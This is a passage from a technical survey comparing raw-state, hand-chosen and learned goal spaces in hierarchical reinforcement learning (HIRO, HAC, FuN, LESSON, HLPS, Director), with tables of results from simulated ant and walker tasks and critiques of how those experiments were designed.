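Nachum and colleagues also tried to avoid the problem by training the worker on random goals for two million steps, freezing it, and then training the manager alone. This did worse than HIRO on the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needs different skills at different stages. It did better on *Ant Gather*, where the ant collects apples and avoids bombs on open ground and needs similar movements throughout. They concluded that their correction was still imperfect.

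### Nested policies

Each policy in HAC has at most H actions (the horizon) to achieve the goal set by the level above. It stops early if the agent achieves that goal or a goal from any higher level. Levy and colleagues set H to 10 for their three-level agents. One action of the top policy can therefore last up to 100 primitive actions, and an episode up to 1,000, but no policy has to learn sequences of more than 10 actions. Their two-level agents generally needed an H of 20 to 30.

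All levels use essentially the same reward, −1 for a decision that doesn't achieve the level's goal and 0 for one that does. Each level therefore learns to reach its goal in as few decisions as possible.

### The toy robot

Levy and colleagues explain HAC's training with a two-level robot that has to reach a yellow flag, with H = 5. The robot starts in state s₀, and its manager sets the goal g₀. The worker takes five actions, misses g₀ and ends up in s₁. The manager then sets another goal, and this repeats until the robot stops in s₅, still short of the flag. It has taken 25 primitive actions and achieved none of its goals. An ordinary agent with this reward would have received −1 at every step, which gives it no indication of what to do differently.

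HAC learns from this failure in two ways. One is a *hindsight action transition*, which replaces the goal in the manager's record with the state that the worker reached. The first decision becomes "from s₀, set the goal s₁, end in s₁", which is what a perfect worker would have produced if the manager had set s₁. HAC does not need the path that a perfect worker would have taken, because the reward depends only on where the robot ended up and where it was meant to go.

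A *hindsight goal transition* also replaces the policy's original goal. For the manager, HAC might use s₅ as the new goal, which makes the last decision a success. The table shows how HAC rewrites the manager's first and last decisions.

| Version of the record | Start | Goal the manager set | End | Manager's own target | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision, as it happened | s₀ | g₀ | s₁ | flag | −1 |
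| First decision, hindsight action | s₀ | s₁ | s₁ | flag | −1 |
| First decision, hindsight action and goal | s₀ | s₁ | s₁ | s₅ | −1 |
| Last decision, hindsight action | s₄ | s₅ | s₅ | flag | −1 |
| Last decision, hindsight action and goal | s₄ | s₅ | s₅ | s₅ | 0 |

The rewritten records let the manager's critic learn values backwards from the target. If the target is s₅, choosing s₅ as the goal from s₄ has a value of 0. Ignoring discounting, choosing s₄ from s₃ has a value of −1, and by the same reasoning choosing s₁ from s₀ has a value of −4. The critic takes the target as an input, so it can apply some of what it learns about s₅ to other targets, including the flag. Even without a reward of 0, the manager can learn from the hindsight actions which goals lie about five primitive actions away.

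HAC treats the worker's records the same way, but the worker's actions are torques and need no correction. It stores each of the first five actions twice, once with the goal g₀ and once with a blank goal. After the fifth action, it replaces the blank goals with a state the robot passed through, such as s₁. The fifth action then gets a reward of 0 because it reached s₁. Every sequence of worker actions therefore produces at least one success, which gives the worker the early signal that HIRO's worker gets from its distance-based reward.

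Nachum and colleagues tried something similar with HIRO's worker, relabelling its stored experience with randomly chosen goals. Training sped up at first, but performance soon levelled off. They suggest this happened because the worker had to learn to satisfy almost any goal, rather than only the ones its manager sets.

Hindsight actions train the manager only on goals that the worker reached within H steps, so they don't teach it to avoid goals that the worker can't reach in that time. HAC therefore also tests some of the manager's original goals and penalises the manager when the worker misses them.

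### The current worker or a perfect one

A goal's value depends on what the current worker would do with it under HIRO's relabelling rule, and on what a perfect worker would do with it under HAC's.

A HIRO record fits only the current worker, so HIRO has to relabel it again as the worker changes. The *hiro pytorch* code does this for every batch of records that the manager trains on. A HAC record stays valid as the worker changes. The worker got from s₀ to s₁ in five actions, so a perfect worker could too, whatever the current one has since learned or forgotten. The manager can therefore learn a route while the worker is still learning to walk.

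Levy and colleagues argue that HIRO's manager may be unable to learn anything meaningful until the worker's behavior stabilizes. If most goals make an unskilled worker fall over, the manager can learn little from accurate records of that worker about which goals are better. HAC has the opposite weakness. Its hindsight transitions encourage the manager to ignore the worker's present abilities and propose the shortest route it has found, even if the worker can't yet follow it. Levy and colleagues acknowledge this, and HAC tests the manager's goals partly to correct it.

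Neither paper settles which rule is better. HAC beat HIRO in the experiments of Levy and colleagues, but it also used hindsight goals at both levels, which HIRO lacks, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the rule for the manager's records. Nachum and colleagues tested something close to a hindsight action when they replaced the goal with a draw centred on the achieved change, and saw no improvement over their own method. That test was preliminary, and hindsight may add less to HIRO because its reward is dense. Nachum and colleagues also wrote that HAC ignored non-stationarity, while Levy and colleagues, in a later text that cites HIRO, present hindsight actions as a solution to that problem.

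The choice also limits which tasks the manager can learn. HIRO's manager adds up the task reward that arrives during the c steps, so it can learn to collect apples and avoid bombs. HAC's manager can only learn tasks that consist of reaching a state. Its reward can't depend on what happens along the way, because HAC has no record of the path a perfect worker would take.

### The hand design in "raw state"

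According to *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration*, much of the research on discovering skills for simulated robots relies, openly or not, on the prior knowledge that skills should control the robot's centre of mass. HIRO's generic goal space avoids this shortcut, and its manager could in principle set a goal for the back left ankle. But people still made several decisions in choosing the goal variables.

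HIRO's goals leave out velocities. In *hiro pytorch*, a goal covers the first 15 numbers of the state, which are the ant's positional values because the environment lists those first. The environment file, almost unchanged from the original HIRO code, takes only the first 15 position values from the simulator, with a comment that this "Ensures only ant obs." The goal space therefore excludes the movable block in *Ant Push*. The manager can set a target position for the ant, but it has to learn from the task reward that moving there will shift the block.

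Nachum and colleagues also set limits on each part of the goal by hand:

- ±10 for x and y
- ±0.5 for z
- ±1 for each of the four orientation numbers
- the robot's own joint limits for the legs

These limits rule out absurd goals, and they also make the worker's reward depend mostly on location, because the largest goal in x contributes 400 times as much to the squared distance as the largest goal in z. They also set the spread of the candidates in relabelling. The manager's exploration noise does not depend on the limits. It has a standard deviation of 1, which the HIRO code released by TensorFlow (2018), Google's machine-learning software project, applies to every dimension. That is a tenth of the limit for x and twice the limit for z, so the manager explores locations finely and torso heights almost at random.

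The released code also contains ways to favour location. It has an optional penalty, with a default weight of zero, on the size of every part of the goal after the first two numbers, which in the ant's state are x and y. Nachum's guide to the code lists a separate setting that runs HIRO on x and y alone, which would put it among the systems with hand-chosen coordinates. Two papers that report comparisons with "HIRO" may therefore be using different goal spaces, one with 15 dimensions and the other with 2.

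HAC's full-state goals include the velocities that HIRO leaves out, which can be useful. In one of Levy and colleagues' tasks, the inverted pendulum, the agent must keep a pole upright. A goal with only positions would count a pole swinging fast through the top as a success, while a goal with velocities can require it to arrive slowly. But a worker with continuous states will never match a target state exactly, so it needs a threshold for how close counts as success. Levy and colleagues say they set these thresholds by hand, for both the task's goals and the manager's, but they don't give the values.

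The thresholds matter a great deal when the goal is a full state. If a worker gets any one variable within its threshold 90% of the time, and the variables are independent, it meets a two-variable goal 81% of the time but a goal covering all 29 numbers in the ant's state less than 5% of the time. A designer can fix this by widening the thresholds on the variables that seem unimportant. A wide enough threshold accepts any value, which removes the variable from the goal, so setting the thresholds is also a way of choosing the goal's coordinates by hand.

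## Head-to-head results and what they measure

Nachum and colleagues ran the most direct test of raw-state against latent goals. They swapped parts of FuN into HIRO and trained each version on four ant tasks. The original HIRO outperformed the modified versions by a wide margin on all four. Later work has relied on this result, so it matters which parts they swapped and what the tasks rewarded.

### HIRO with parts of FuN swapped in

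In *Ant Gather*, the score is the number of apples the ant collects minus the number of bombs it hits. In the other three tasks, it is the success rate, the share of test episodes that end with the ant within 5 units of the target. *Ant Maze* draws a new random target for each training episode, but in tests the target is always at the far end of the corridor. Nachum and colleagues tested the current policy over 50 episodes after every 50,000 training steps and reported results for the best policy from 10 million steps. The table shows averages over ten runs with different random seeds.

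| Version | Ant Gather (score) | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 ± 1.49 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 0.66 ± 0.07 |
| HIRO with a learned representation | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| HIRO with a cosine reward | 0.85 ± 1.17 | 0.16 ± 0.33 | 0.06 ± 0.17 | 0.07 ± 0.22 |
| HIRO with a stand-in for the transition policy gradient | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.56 ± 0.39 | 0.01 ± 0.02 |
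| All three changes together ("FuN") | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

Nachum and colleagues label the ± figures standard errors, but ten success rates between 0 and 1 can't have a standard error above about 0.17, and the table includes 0.39 and 0.33. The figures are probably standard deviations, which measure the spread between runs. If so, the cosine version's 0.16 ± 0.33 on *Ant Maze* could reflect roughly two runs with 80% success and eight with none, rather than ten mediocre runs.

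Nachum and colleagues' version with a learned representation comes closest to isolating the choice of coordinates. They added a network with two hidden layers that maps observations to a vector space, where the manager set goals and the worker earned its reward. Goals were still relative and the reward still depended on distance, so the type of goal stayed the same while the mapping from observations to goals changed. Success rates on the three navigation tasks fell from 0.99, 0.92 and 0.66 to zero.

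The result fits Nachum and colleagues' argument that raw goals give the worker an early training signal, but two other features of the test could have contributed. The new network processed the observations before they reached either policy, so it changed the policies' inputs as well as the goals. If it discarded something the worker needed in order to walk, the worker would have failed with any goal space. The test also paired a learned space, which has no fixed units, with a distance-based reward. A version with a learned representation, the cosine reward and HIRO's unchanged relabelling would have been a fairer test of latent goals, but the table does not include one.

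The cosine version makes the opposite change, keeping goals in raw coordinates but rewarding the worker only for direction. Success on *Ant Maze* dropped to 0.16, so switching from displacements to directions, without any latent space, produced most of the drop seen with the learned representation.

One likely reason is that the cosine reward, as in FuN, doesn't depend on how far the ant moves. The far end of the maze is 48 units away along the middle of the corridor, and an episode lasts 500 steps. If the manager sets a goal every ten steps and the ant moves half a unit in the right direction for each goal, the worker earns close to the maximum reward but the ant covers only 25 units in the episode. In FuN, the worker also receives the task reward, which can make up for this. HIRO's worker doesn't, and Nachum and colleagues do not list the task reward among the parts of FuN that they copied.

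The transition policy gradient has no exact equivalent in HIRO, so Nachum and colleagues approximated it with a form of model-based relabelling that sampled goals around the achieved change, with a standard deviation of 1 unit in x and y. This version did fairly well on *Ant Push*, although its runs varied a lot, and failed completely on *Ant Maze*. HIRO without any correction did quite well on all but the two hardest tasks, *Ant Push* and *Ant Fall*, so on the maze this approximation was apparently worse than using the old records unchanged. A possible explanation is that the manager trains only on goals that were roughly achieved, so it never learns what happens when it sets a goal of ten units and the worker moves one. HAC provides this information by testing goals.

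Each change alone was enough to ruin HIRO's performance on at least two of the four tasks. We can't tell from the combined version's zeros whether the changes made each other worse, because the learned representation had already brought success to zero. Zero was also a common score on these tasks. Nachum and colleagues tested SNN4HRL, which first trains a set of varied skills and then a manager that switches between them, and VIME, a non-hierarchical exploration method. Neither scored above 0.02 on any of the three navigation tasks, and a flat version of HIRO's own learner made almost no progress.

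Results on *Ant Gather* are more graded. SNN4HRL scored 1.92 and VIME 1.42, and both beat every version that used FuN's components. VIME could match HIRO, but it needed more than 25 million steps, while HIRO needed a few million.

### How closely the copy resembled FuN

No official code for FuN was available when Nachum and colleagues submitted their paper, so they rebuilt three of the four main ideas they named inside their own system. They left out the fourth, the dilated LSTM, because their tasks are low-dimensional and fully observed. That is reasonable for an ant whose position and velocity are in the observations at every step, but Vezhnevets and colleagues had found that FuN failed catastrophically with an ordinary LSTM in place of the dilated one.

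The copy also differs from FuN in ways that receive less attention. FuN learned from fresh experience, whereas the copy learned from HIRO's replay buffer, and Nachum and colleagues don't list FuN's summing of goals among the parts they copied. Unlike FuN's own rule, the stand-in for the transition policy gradient replaces the goals in stored records regardless of how much reward followed, and relies on the manager's critic to estimate which goals were worthwhile. The last row of the table is therefore best read as the score of HIRO with three FuN-like changes, and FuN's own score on these tasks remains unknown.

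The learned-representation result shows what happened when HIRO's own manager had to use a learned space, so it does not depend on how faithful the copy was. This is close to the question of latent against raw coordinates, but the tasks limit what the result can show. On the navigation tasks, the ant's observations are just over thirty numbers, including its x and y position. The task reward is minus the distance to the target in x and y, with z added in *Ant Fall*, and HIRO's goals include the same coordinates. A learned goal map could at best recover the variables HIRO already had, and it had to do so while both policies were learning to use it.

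FuN was designed for images, and Nachum and colleagues used no image-based tasks. Each paper therefore evaluates the designs on the kind of observation that suits its own design.

### HAC against HIRO

Levy and colleagues compared HAC with HIRO on three simulated robotics tasks: balancing an inverted pendulum, moving a UR5 robot arm to a target, and moving an ant to a target. HAC had a much higher success rate on all three. They used two-level HAC because HIRO has only two levels, even though HAC did better with three levels on every task they tried. They reported the results as learning curves, with no table of final scores.

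Both systems set goals in the environment's own state variables, so the comparison can't show whether raw or latent goals work better. Levy and colleagues point to two key differences, hindsight and the rule for correcting the manager's records, both of which concern training. The goal type and the worker's reward also differ, so the result isn't evidence that absolute goals work better than relative ones.

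The choice of tasks probably helped HAC. Levy and colleagues designed it to learn from sparse rewards, and they argue that HIRO is less efficient there because it lacks hindsight. HIRO's navigation tasks reward the manager for any progress towards the target, which makes hindsight less necessary, but the comparison includes none of HIRO's four tasks. Levy and colleagues also tested HAC, but not HIRO, on an ant navigating four rooms, the most maze-like of their robotics tasks.

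"Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight" doesn't include an experiment with FuN either. It compares HAC with HIRO because HIRO had outperformed FuN and option-critic, so any claim that HAC is better than FuN depends on the rebuilt version of FuN in the table above.

### HIRO without a position sensor

HIRO's results on *Ant Gather* depended on the ant observing its own x and y position, which a real robot might not be able to do. Li, Florensa and colleagues (2019), in *Sub-Policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested HIRO without this information, and it performed poorly. In their version, the ant senses its posture and velocities, plus two sets of ten distance readings, one for apples and one for bombs. Each reading gives the distance to the nearest object in a 36-degree slice around the ant.

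Li and colleagues used HIRO's published code to compare runs with and without the true x and y position. They concluded that knowing the position was critical to HIRO's success. They show the comparison only as a graph, so the size of the gap is hard to state precisely.

This happens because HIRO's goals, without x and y, cover only the ant's posture. The manager can set goals for crouching or turning, but not for moving two units to the left. Even when an apple shows up in the distance readings, the manager has no way to send the worker there. Worse, the worker earns its full reward for holding the goal posture while staying in place.

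Removing x and y takes them out of the policies' inputs as well as the goals, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The change to the inputs is the less likely cause. Apples and bombs appear in random places in each episode, so the ant's absolute position is little help in deciding where to go, and the distance readings already show what is nearby. Methods without goals also learned the task from the same sensors. A flat agent scored 2.25, and HiPPO, the method Li and colleagues proposed, scored 3.84 with a fixed horizon and 3.22 with a random one. HiPPO's manager doesn't set goals. It picks one of six sub-policies to run for a number of steps, and both levels learn from the task reward. The scores here aren't comparable with HIRO's 3.02 in the earlier table, because these episodes last 5,000 steps instead of 500.

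This is the reverse of the FuN comparison. Raw coordinates do very well when the state includes the variables that matter for the task, and the same algorithm fails when it doesn't. The experiment does not show that a latent goal space would have done better, because Li and colleagues did not try one. A learned goal map with access only to postures and distance readings would have to infer movement from those signals, perhaps from the shrinking distance to an apple as the ant walks towards it.

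### Goal features that suit one task and not another

The best variables to use as goals depend on the task, even when every relevant variable is available. *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* tests this with a simulated two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane. The possible goal features are the torso's forward position, height, and rotation, and the position of each foot relative to the body. Each of the 31 combinations of these five features is a different hand-chosen goal space.

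The experiment first trained one worker to reach random goals in all 31 goal spaces, in an empty environment with no task. It then trained a separate manager for each combination of goal space and task. In the seven tasks, the walker had to jump hurdles, duck under bars, do both in turn, climb and descend stairs, cross gaps, kick a ball at a target on a wall, or balance a pole. Every task gives sparse rewards except pole balancing, which gives a reward at each step until the pole falls.

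No goal space was best on every task. Torso features alone worked well on most tasks but poorly on the gaps and ball-kicking tasks. Goals for the feet were crucial for kicking the ball, although even with them few runs came close to the best possible score. Using all five features allowed some learning on every task, but a smaller set generally did better.

The table shows average scores over nine runs after 7.5 million steps. The best fixed set for each task is the one that scored highest after all 31 were tried. HSD-3, the paper's proposed method, has a third policy that picks a set of features each time the manager sets a goal. HIRO-SAC is a version of HIRO that uses a different learning algorithm and has all five features as its goal space.

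| Task | All features | Best fixed set | HSD-3 | HIRO-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdles | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 0.4 |
| Bars | 11.0 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 0.9 |
| Hurdles and bars | 10.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| Stairs | 15.2 | 16.2 | 17.2 | 0.0 |
| Gaps | 14.5 | 14.0 | 15.1 | −0.1 |
| Ball and wall | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Pole balancing | 789.5 | 868.2 | 876.0 | 23.8 |

Using all the features instead of only the best ones lowered scores by at most about 15% on the tasks with fairly consistent runs. On the gaps task, scores varied too much between runs for the differences to mean much. A bad narrow choice lowered scores much more, as the torso-only goals showed. A designer who doesn't know the task is therefore safer with the broad goal space. Finding the best narrow one required training a manager for each of the 31 goal spaces.

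HSD-3's lead on the stairs and the ball suggests that the best features can change within a task. On the stairs, HSD-3 mostly controlled the torso going up and set explicit goals for the right foot going down, to keep the walker balanced. A more complex robot, a humanoid with 21 joints, also did best with different features on different tasks. The full feature set was its best fixed choice on hurdles and stairs, but on the bars it did best with goals for forward position and leaning.

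HIRO-SAC used the same features as the "all features" agent but learned almost nothing. The goal space can't explain that gap, so the worker's training probably does. The other agents started with a worker that had already trained for about 10 million steps, while HIRO-SAC had to train both levels from scratch on tasks with few rewards. On these tasks, pretraining the worker made a far larger difference than choosing between all the features and the best ones.

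Rescaling may also have hurt HIRO-SAC's results. Its goal space rescales every feature to a range from −1 to 1 so that none dominates the distance. The original HIRO did not do this, so location counted most. To measure the effect of rescaling, *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* includes a version of HIRO on *Ant Maze* that divides each part of the worker's error by the manager's limit for it. The largest allowed change in a joint angle then counted as much as the largest allowed change in x. Over three runs, the ant could reach only the nearest of three test targets, at (16, 0), the end of the first stretch of corridor. A later method with a learned goal space also failed when its inputs were rescaled, reaching none of the targets.

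This changes how to interpret HIRO's 0.99 on *Ant Maze*. Its goals cover the ant's whole posture, but hand-set limits made its reward count location far more than anything else. The comparison with FuN was therefore between a learned space and raw coordinates already weighted toward location, which is what the maze required.

### What each choice cost, and with which observations

With the ant's position in the observations, HIRO's success rate on the navigation tasks fell to zero when its goals were no longer raw coordinates. Replacing displacements with directions lowered the success rate by 83 percentage points on *Ant Maze*, 86 on *Ant Push* and 59 on *Ant Fall*. These results are for HIRO with a worker that earned no task reward, and a system designed around directions could lose much less.

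When the agent observed only body sensors and distance readings, using raw states as goals was a disadvantage. HIRO's manager could no longer set goals for movement, while a flat agent could still learn the task. It is unknown how much raw goals hurt performance with images, because none of these experiments had a manager choose target images.

Hand-chosen features reduce performance little when they fit the task and a lot when they don't, so the designer has to know in advance which features fit or search for them. The effect of using absolute rather than relative goals in raw coordinates has not been measured, because HAC and HIRO differ in too many other ways to isolate it.

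The missing experiment would compare latent and raw goals using the same training algorithm and the same kind of reward for the worker, first with the robot's position in the observations and then without it. Existing results give good reason to expect raw goals to do better when the position is included. When it is left out, the results show only that HIRO's raw goals fail.

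## Learned goal spaces with a training objective of their own

A goal space learned only from the task reward can have gaps, and using the full state as the goal space gives the manager too many variables to set. To avoid both problems, Nachum, Gu and colleagues looked for a goal map with only a few dimensions and a training objective that doesn't use the task reward. Several groups have since proposed other objectives.

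### What a goal space can rule out

To compare goal spaces, Nachum, Gu and colleagues first defined how much reward one can cost. Let Ψ(s, g) be the behaviour that the worker produces in state s when the manager sets goal g. The manager affects the environment only through Ψ, so it can't use a behaviour that no goal produces. The *sub-optimality* of Ψ is the largest gap, over all states s, between two values:

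SubOpt(Ψ) = max over s of [V*(s) − V_hier(s)]

The measure compares V*(s), the value of state s under the best unrestricted policy, with V_hier(s), its value under the best manager that has to work through goals. Because it assumes that the manager has already found the best goals, it counts only the behaviours that a goal space rules out and ignores how hard it is to choose goals in that space. Using the full state as the goal space loses almost nothing by this measure, so Nachum, Gu and colleagues also had to limit the number of dimensions, which they set at two.

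Their Theorem 1 covers the simplest case, where the manager sets a goal at every step. For each state s and action a, look for a goal φ(s, a) that makes the worker produce nearly the same next state as a would have. (This φ has nothing to do with FuN's projection.) The theorem compares the two distributions over next states by their *total variation distance*, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If some φ keeps this distance at or below ε for every s and a, then

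SubOpt(Ψ) ≤ Cε, with C = 2γR/(1−γ)²,

where R is the largest possible reward in absolute terms. The worker doesn't have to reproduce the action itself, only its effect.

With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the constant C is 19,800. Rewards between −1 and 1 give values between −100 and 100, so two values can differ by at most 200, and the bound is trivially true once ε exceeds about 0.01. To guarantee that the goal space lowers the value by at most a tenth of that range, ε would have to be at most about 0.001.

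The version for longer horizons allows a larger mismatch. Its constant simplifies to 2γR/((1−γ)(1−γ^c)), which is about 2,070 for c = 10, so the bound becomes informative once ε is below about 0.097. ε is a weighted average of the mismatch over the ten steps, with 91% of the weight on the last one, and it has to stay below that threshold for every possible ten-step behaviour.

Total variation distance also treats near misses the same as large ones. In a deterministic simulator, each action leads to exactly one next state, so the distance between two outcomes is 0 if they match exactly and 1 if they differ by even a millimetre. A worker with goals in x and y can't reproduce every combination of joint angles, so ε is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Yet the paper's own experiments used x and y as the "oracle" goal space, the standard for the learned spaces. Training also reduces only the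 average mismatch over stored experience, while the theorem needs the worst case to be small. The bound is useful mainly as a guide to what to train.

### Predicting where a behaviour leads

Nachum, Gu and colleagues train φ and the goal map f together:

1. Take a state s_t from the replay buffer, along with the c actions that followed it.
2. Feed them to φ, which predicts a point in the latent space. Its output is f(s_t) plus a learned displacement.
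3. Move the prediction and f(s_{t+k}) closer together, where s_{t+k} is one of the c states that came next.
4. Move the prediction and the latent points of randomly drawn states further apart.

For one example, the loss is

D(f(s_{t+k}), φ) + log E[exp(−D(f(s̃), φ))],

where D is a distance and E is the average over random states s̃ from the buffer. Objectives that pull matching pairs together and push other pairs apart are known as *contrastive*.

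Without step 4, f could make every prediction perfect by sending every state to the same point. Step 4 forces f to keep whatever distinguishes the state the ant reached from the other states in the buffer. f can't encode everything about a state in two numbers, and location is probably the most useful thing to keep, because the same joint angles recur all over the maze.

The manager outputs a change of up to 10 units in each latent dimension, so its goals are relative and have a magnitude, as in HIRO. The theory also adds two terms to the worker's usual reward of −D(f(s′), g), one favouring states that are common in the buffer and the other favouring states that the worker's current behaviour rarely produces, so that its outcomes spread around the goal.

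The experiments used HIRO's three navigation tasks, a maze for a point mass, and two tasks in which the ant pushes a small block to a target. They compared the contrastive map with other goal spaces, including x and y, the whole observation, a map trained end to end on the task reward, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained to compress an observation and then reconstruct it. Each method trained for 10 million steps in each of ten trials. Outside the point-mass tasks, only the contrastive map came close to the performance of x and y, and most of the others made no progress. Nachum, Gu and colleagues attribute the VAE's failure to having to reconstruct everything, including joint velocities that vary a lot and hardly matter.

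The failure of the whole observation matters more for judging raw-state goals. Raw goals did badly when the manager had to choose a target for every observed variable, even though those variables included the ant's position. HIRO's goal space, which contains only the positional variables, did about as well as x and y in the same study, so HIRO's success with raw coordinates was partly due to its hand-designed goal space.

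In a second set of tests, Nachum, Gu and colleagues removed x and y from the observations and added a small top-down image of the surroundings. HIRO did much worse, while the contrastive map still approached the x and y oracle. Unlike the test of HIRO without a position sensor, this comparison includes a learned goal space that worked under the same conditions. However, the image makes the problem fairly easy. It has 5 by 5 pixels and three channels, for walls, movable blocks and chasms, which amounts to 75 numbers with no texture or perspective. The ant's position can be inferred from how the walls are split between pixels. The manager's reward at every step was also still the true distance to the target.

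In the maze with the block, the learned map responded much more strongly to the block's coordinates than to the ant's. HIRO's goals don't include the block. The objective contains no reward, so the emphasis must have come from the map's training experience, in which a successful agent was moving the block. The map also transferred to some extent. Nachum, Gu and colleagues froze a map trained on *Ant Maze* and used it to train agents on a reflected version of the maze and on *Ant Push*, and the agents did well on both.

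### Features that change slowly

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2021) proposed a simpler objective, called LESSON, in *Learning Subgoal Representations with Slow Dynamics*. Its loss has two terms. The first is the distance the latent state moves in one environment step. The second is a fixed margin m minus the distance it moves over c steps, or zero if that distance exceeds m. Minimizing the loss therefore favors a map whose output changes little from one step to the next but a lot over c steps. A map that sent every state to the same point would make the first term zero, but the second term would equal m.

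For a walking ant, this favours position. A knee swings back and forth, so its angle can change as much in one step as over ten. A torso that moves 0.1 units per step in one direction covers a whole unit in ten steps.

Li, Zheng and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that slow features help exploration. They assume that the manager, with no task reward yet, sets random goals near the current state and that the worker always reaches them, so the agent takes a random walk with one large step per goal. Fast features cover their range whether or not the manager controls them, but slow ones spread out only if it does. For a fixed number of goal dimensions, choosing the slowest features therefore brings the explored states closest to a wide, even spread. The proof also assumes deterministic transitions and features that vary independently. A simulated ant violates the independence assumption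 because its torso moves only if its legs do, and early in training no worker reaches every goal.

The LESSON paper compared one-dimensional goal spaces on a chain of 64 states, with the position written in binary and no reward. Using the lowest binary digit, which flips at every move, gave the worst exploration. A randomly chosen digit did better, and LESSON explored most efficiently, ahead of the contrastive map. On *Ant Maze*, LESSON reached a success rate of 100% after 1.5 million steps, more than twice as fast as the contrastive method.

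The *Ant Maze* reward was dense. *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning* (2021) introduced HESS, a successor to LESSON, and tested it on tasks with sparse rewards. LESSON had a good goal space but couldn't solve these tasks because nothing encouraged its manager to explore. HESS rewards its manager for choosing new goals that the agent might reach.

HESS also reduces non-stationarity by limiting changes to the parts of the map that already fit the objective. *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Latent Landmark Graphs* (2023) keeps a similar limit but drops LESSON's margin. Its penalty is β/(dⁿ + ε), where d is the latent distance covered over c steps. The penalty keeps shrinking as d grows, so the objective always favours spreading distant states further apart.

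### A probability distribution over goal maps

Most goal maps assign each state a single point, even in regions the agent has barely visited. HLPS, introduced by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the single map with a distribution over possible maps.

HLPS starts with an ordinary network that gives each state a provisional latent point. It treats these points as noisy measurements and smooths them with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions that makes nearby inputs have similar outputs. Suppose the network places two states at 1 and 2 on one latent dimension. If the correlation between the states is 0.8 and the noise variance is half the process variance, the smoothed positions are about 1.03 and 1.32. If two states are far apart, their correlation is close to zero and they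 barely affect each other. Training sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance and how much noise to assume. The system uses the mean of the resulting distribution as the latent point, so the manager and worker still handle single vectors.

The smoothing in HLPS depends on the straight-line distance between raw states, so the units of the raw variables still influence its learned latent space.

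Wang and colleagues compared HLPS with LESSON, HESS and several systems with hand-chosen goals. The table shows success rates after 5 million steps, averaged over ten runs. The reward was dense, and the observations included the ant's position. HRAC is a later system that uses hand-chosen goals with a constraint to keep them reachable, and TD3 is a flat algorithm.

| Method | Goal space | Ant Maze | Large Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
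|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLPS | Learned, probabilistic | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| HESS | Learned, slow features | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| LESSON | Learned, slow features | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| HRAC | Hand-chosen | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| HIRO | Hand-chosen | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Oracle | x and y | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| TD3 | None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

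All three learned spaces beat x and y on every task, which is unexpected given earlier results. One possible reason is that straight-line distance in x and y is misleading in a maze. Wang and colleagues report that distances in HLPS's latent space roughly match the number of steps needed to get between two places. They say this isn't true of LESSON or HESS, so it can't explain why those two also beat x and y.

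HIRO's score of zero on *Ant Push* is hard to reconcile with the 0.92 in its own paper. Wang and colleagues made the test harder by counting a run as successful only if the ant ended within 1.5 units of the target, instead of 5. They also trained for half as long, and their list of official implementations doesn't include HIRO's. Hand-chosen coordinates can't be why HIRO and HRAC scored almost nothing, because the x and y oracle scored 0.70 on the same task. The rest of the training algorithm affects scores on this task too much for the table to isolate the effect of the goal space.

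Learned spaces had their clearest advantage when Wang and colleagues hid x and y, added the same kind of 5 by 5 picture, and made the ant's position noisy. They tested eight settings, using four mazes with dense and sparse rewards. HRAC scored 0.01 or less in seven of them. LESSON scored between 0.19 and 0.73, and HLPS between 0.57 and 0.87.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, LESSON learned some tasks with sparse rewards, scoring 0.77 on a noisy *Ant Maze* without the picture, for example, but it couldn't solve the sparse tasks in the HESS paper. Those tasks had a fixed start and a fixed target. Wang and colleagues drew both at random during training, so some targets were probably close enough for the agent to reach by chance, and learning could start from those.

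### Director's discrete goals

Hafner and colleagues' agent, Director, learns from 64 by 64 colour images. It trains a *world model*, a set of networks that compress the history of images into a latent state of 1,024 numbers and predict how that state will change. The world model learns to reconstruct the images and predict the rewards, so its latent space does not depend on the manager or the worker.

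Choosing 1,024 continuous numbers would be very hard for a manager. Director compresses its choice in the following way.

1. A goal autoencoder learns to turn a latent state into a code made of eight symbols, each with eight possible values, and to turn the code back into an approximate latent state.
2. Every eight steps, the manager picks a value for each of the eight symbols.
3. The autoencoder's decoder turns the code into a full latent state of 1,024 numbers, which becomes the worker's goal.
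4. The worker acts for eight steps, and its reward measures how closely the latent state matches the goal in direction and length.

Director's manager can produce 8⁸ (about 16.8 million) different codes, but it makes only eight choices for each one, each among eight symbols. It can also generalise between codes that share symbols. The worker receives the decoded goal instead of the code, so its task stays roughly the same if the code changes during training. Director's goals are absolute because each one is a point in the latent space.

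Director's manager and worker both learn inside the world model, on imagined sequences of 16 steps that start from real experience. The current worker produces these sequences, so Director doesn't need HIRO's relabelling. Each sequence contains only two of the manager's decisions, and a critic estimates the reward after the sequence ends.

The manager's reward is the task reward plus a small novelty bonus, which is the goal autoencoder's reconstruction error on the states that the agent reaches. This error is high for unfamiliar states. In an ablation, Director needed the bonus to learn the ant maze. Also giving the worker a novelty bonus made performance worse because its leg movements became too chaotic.

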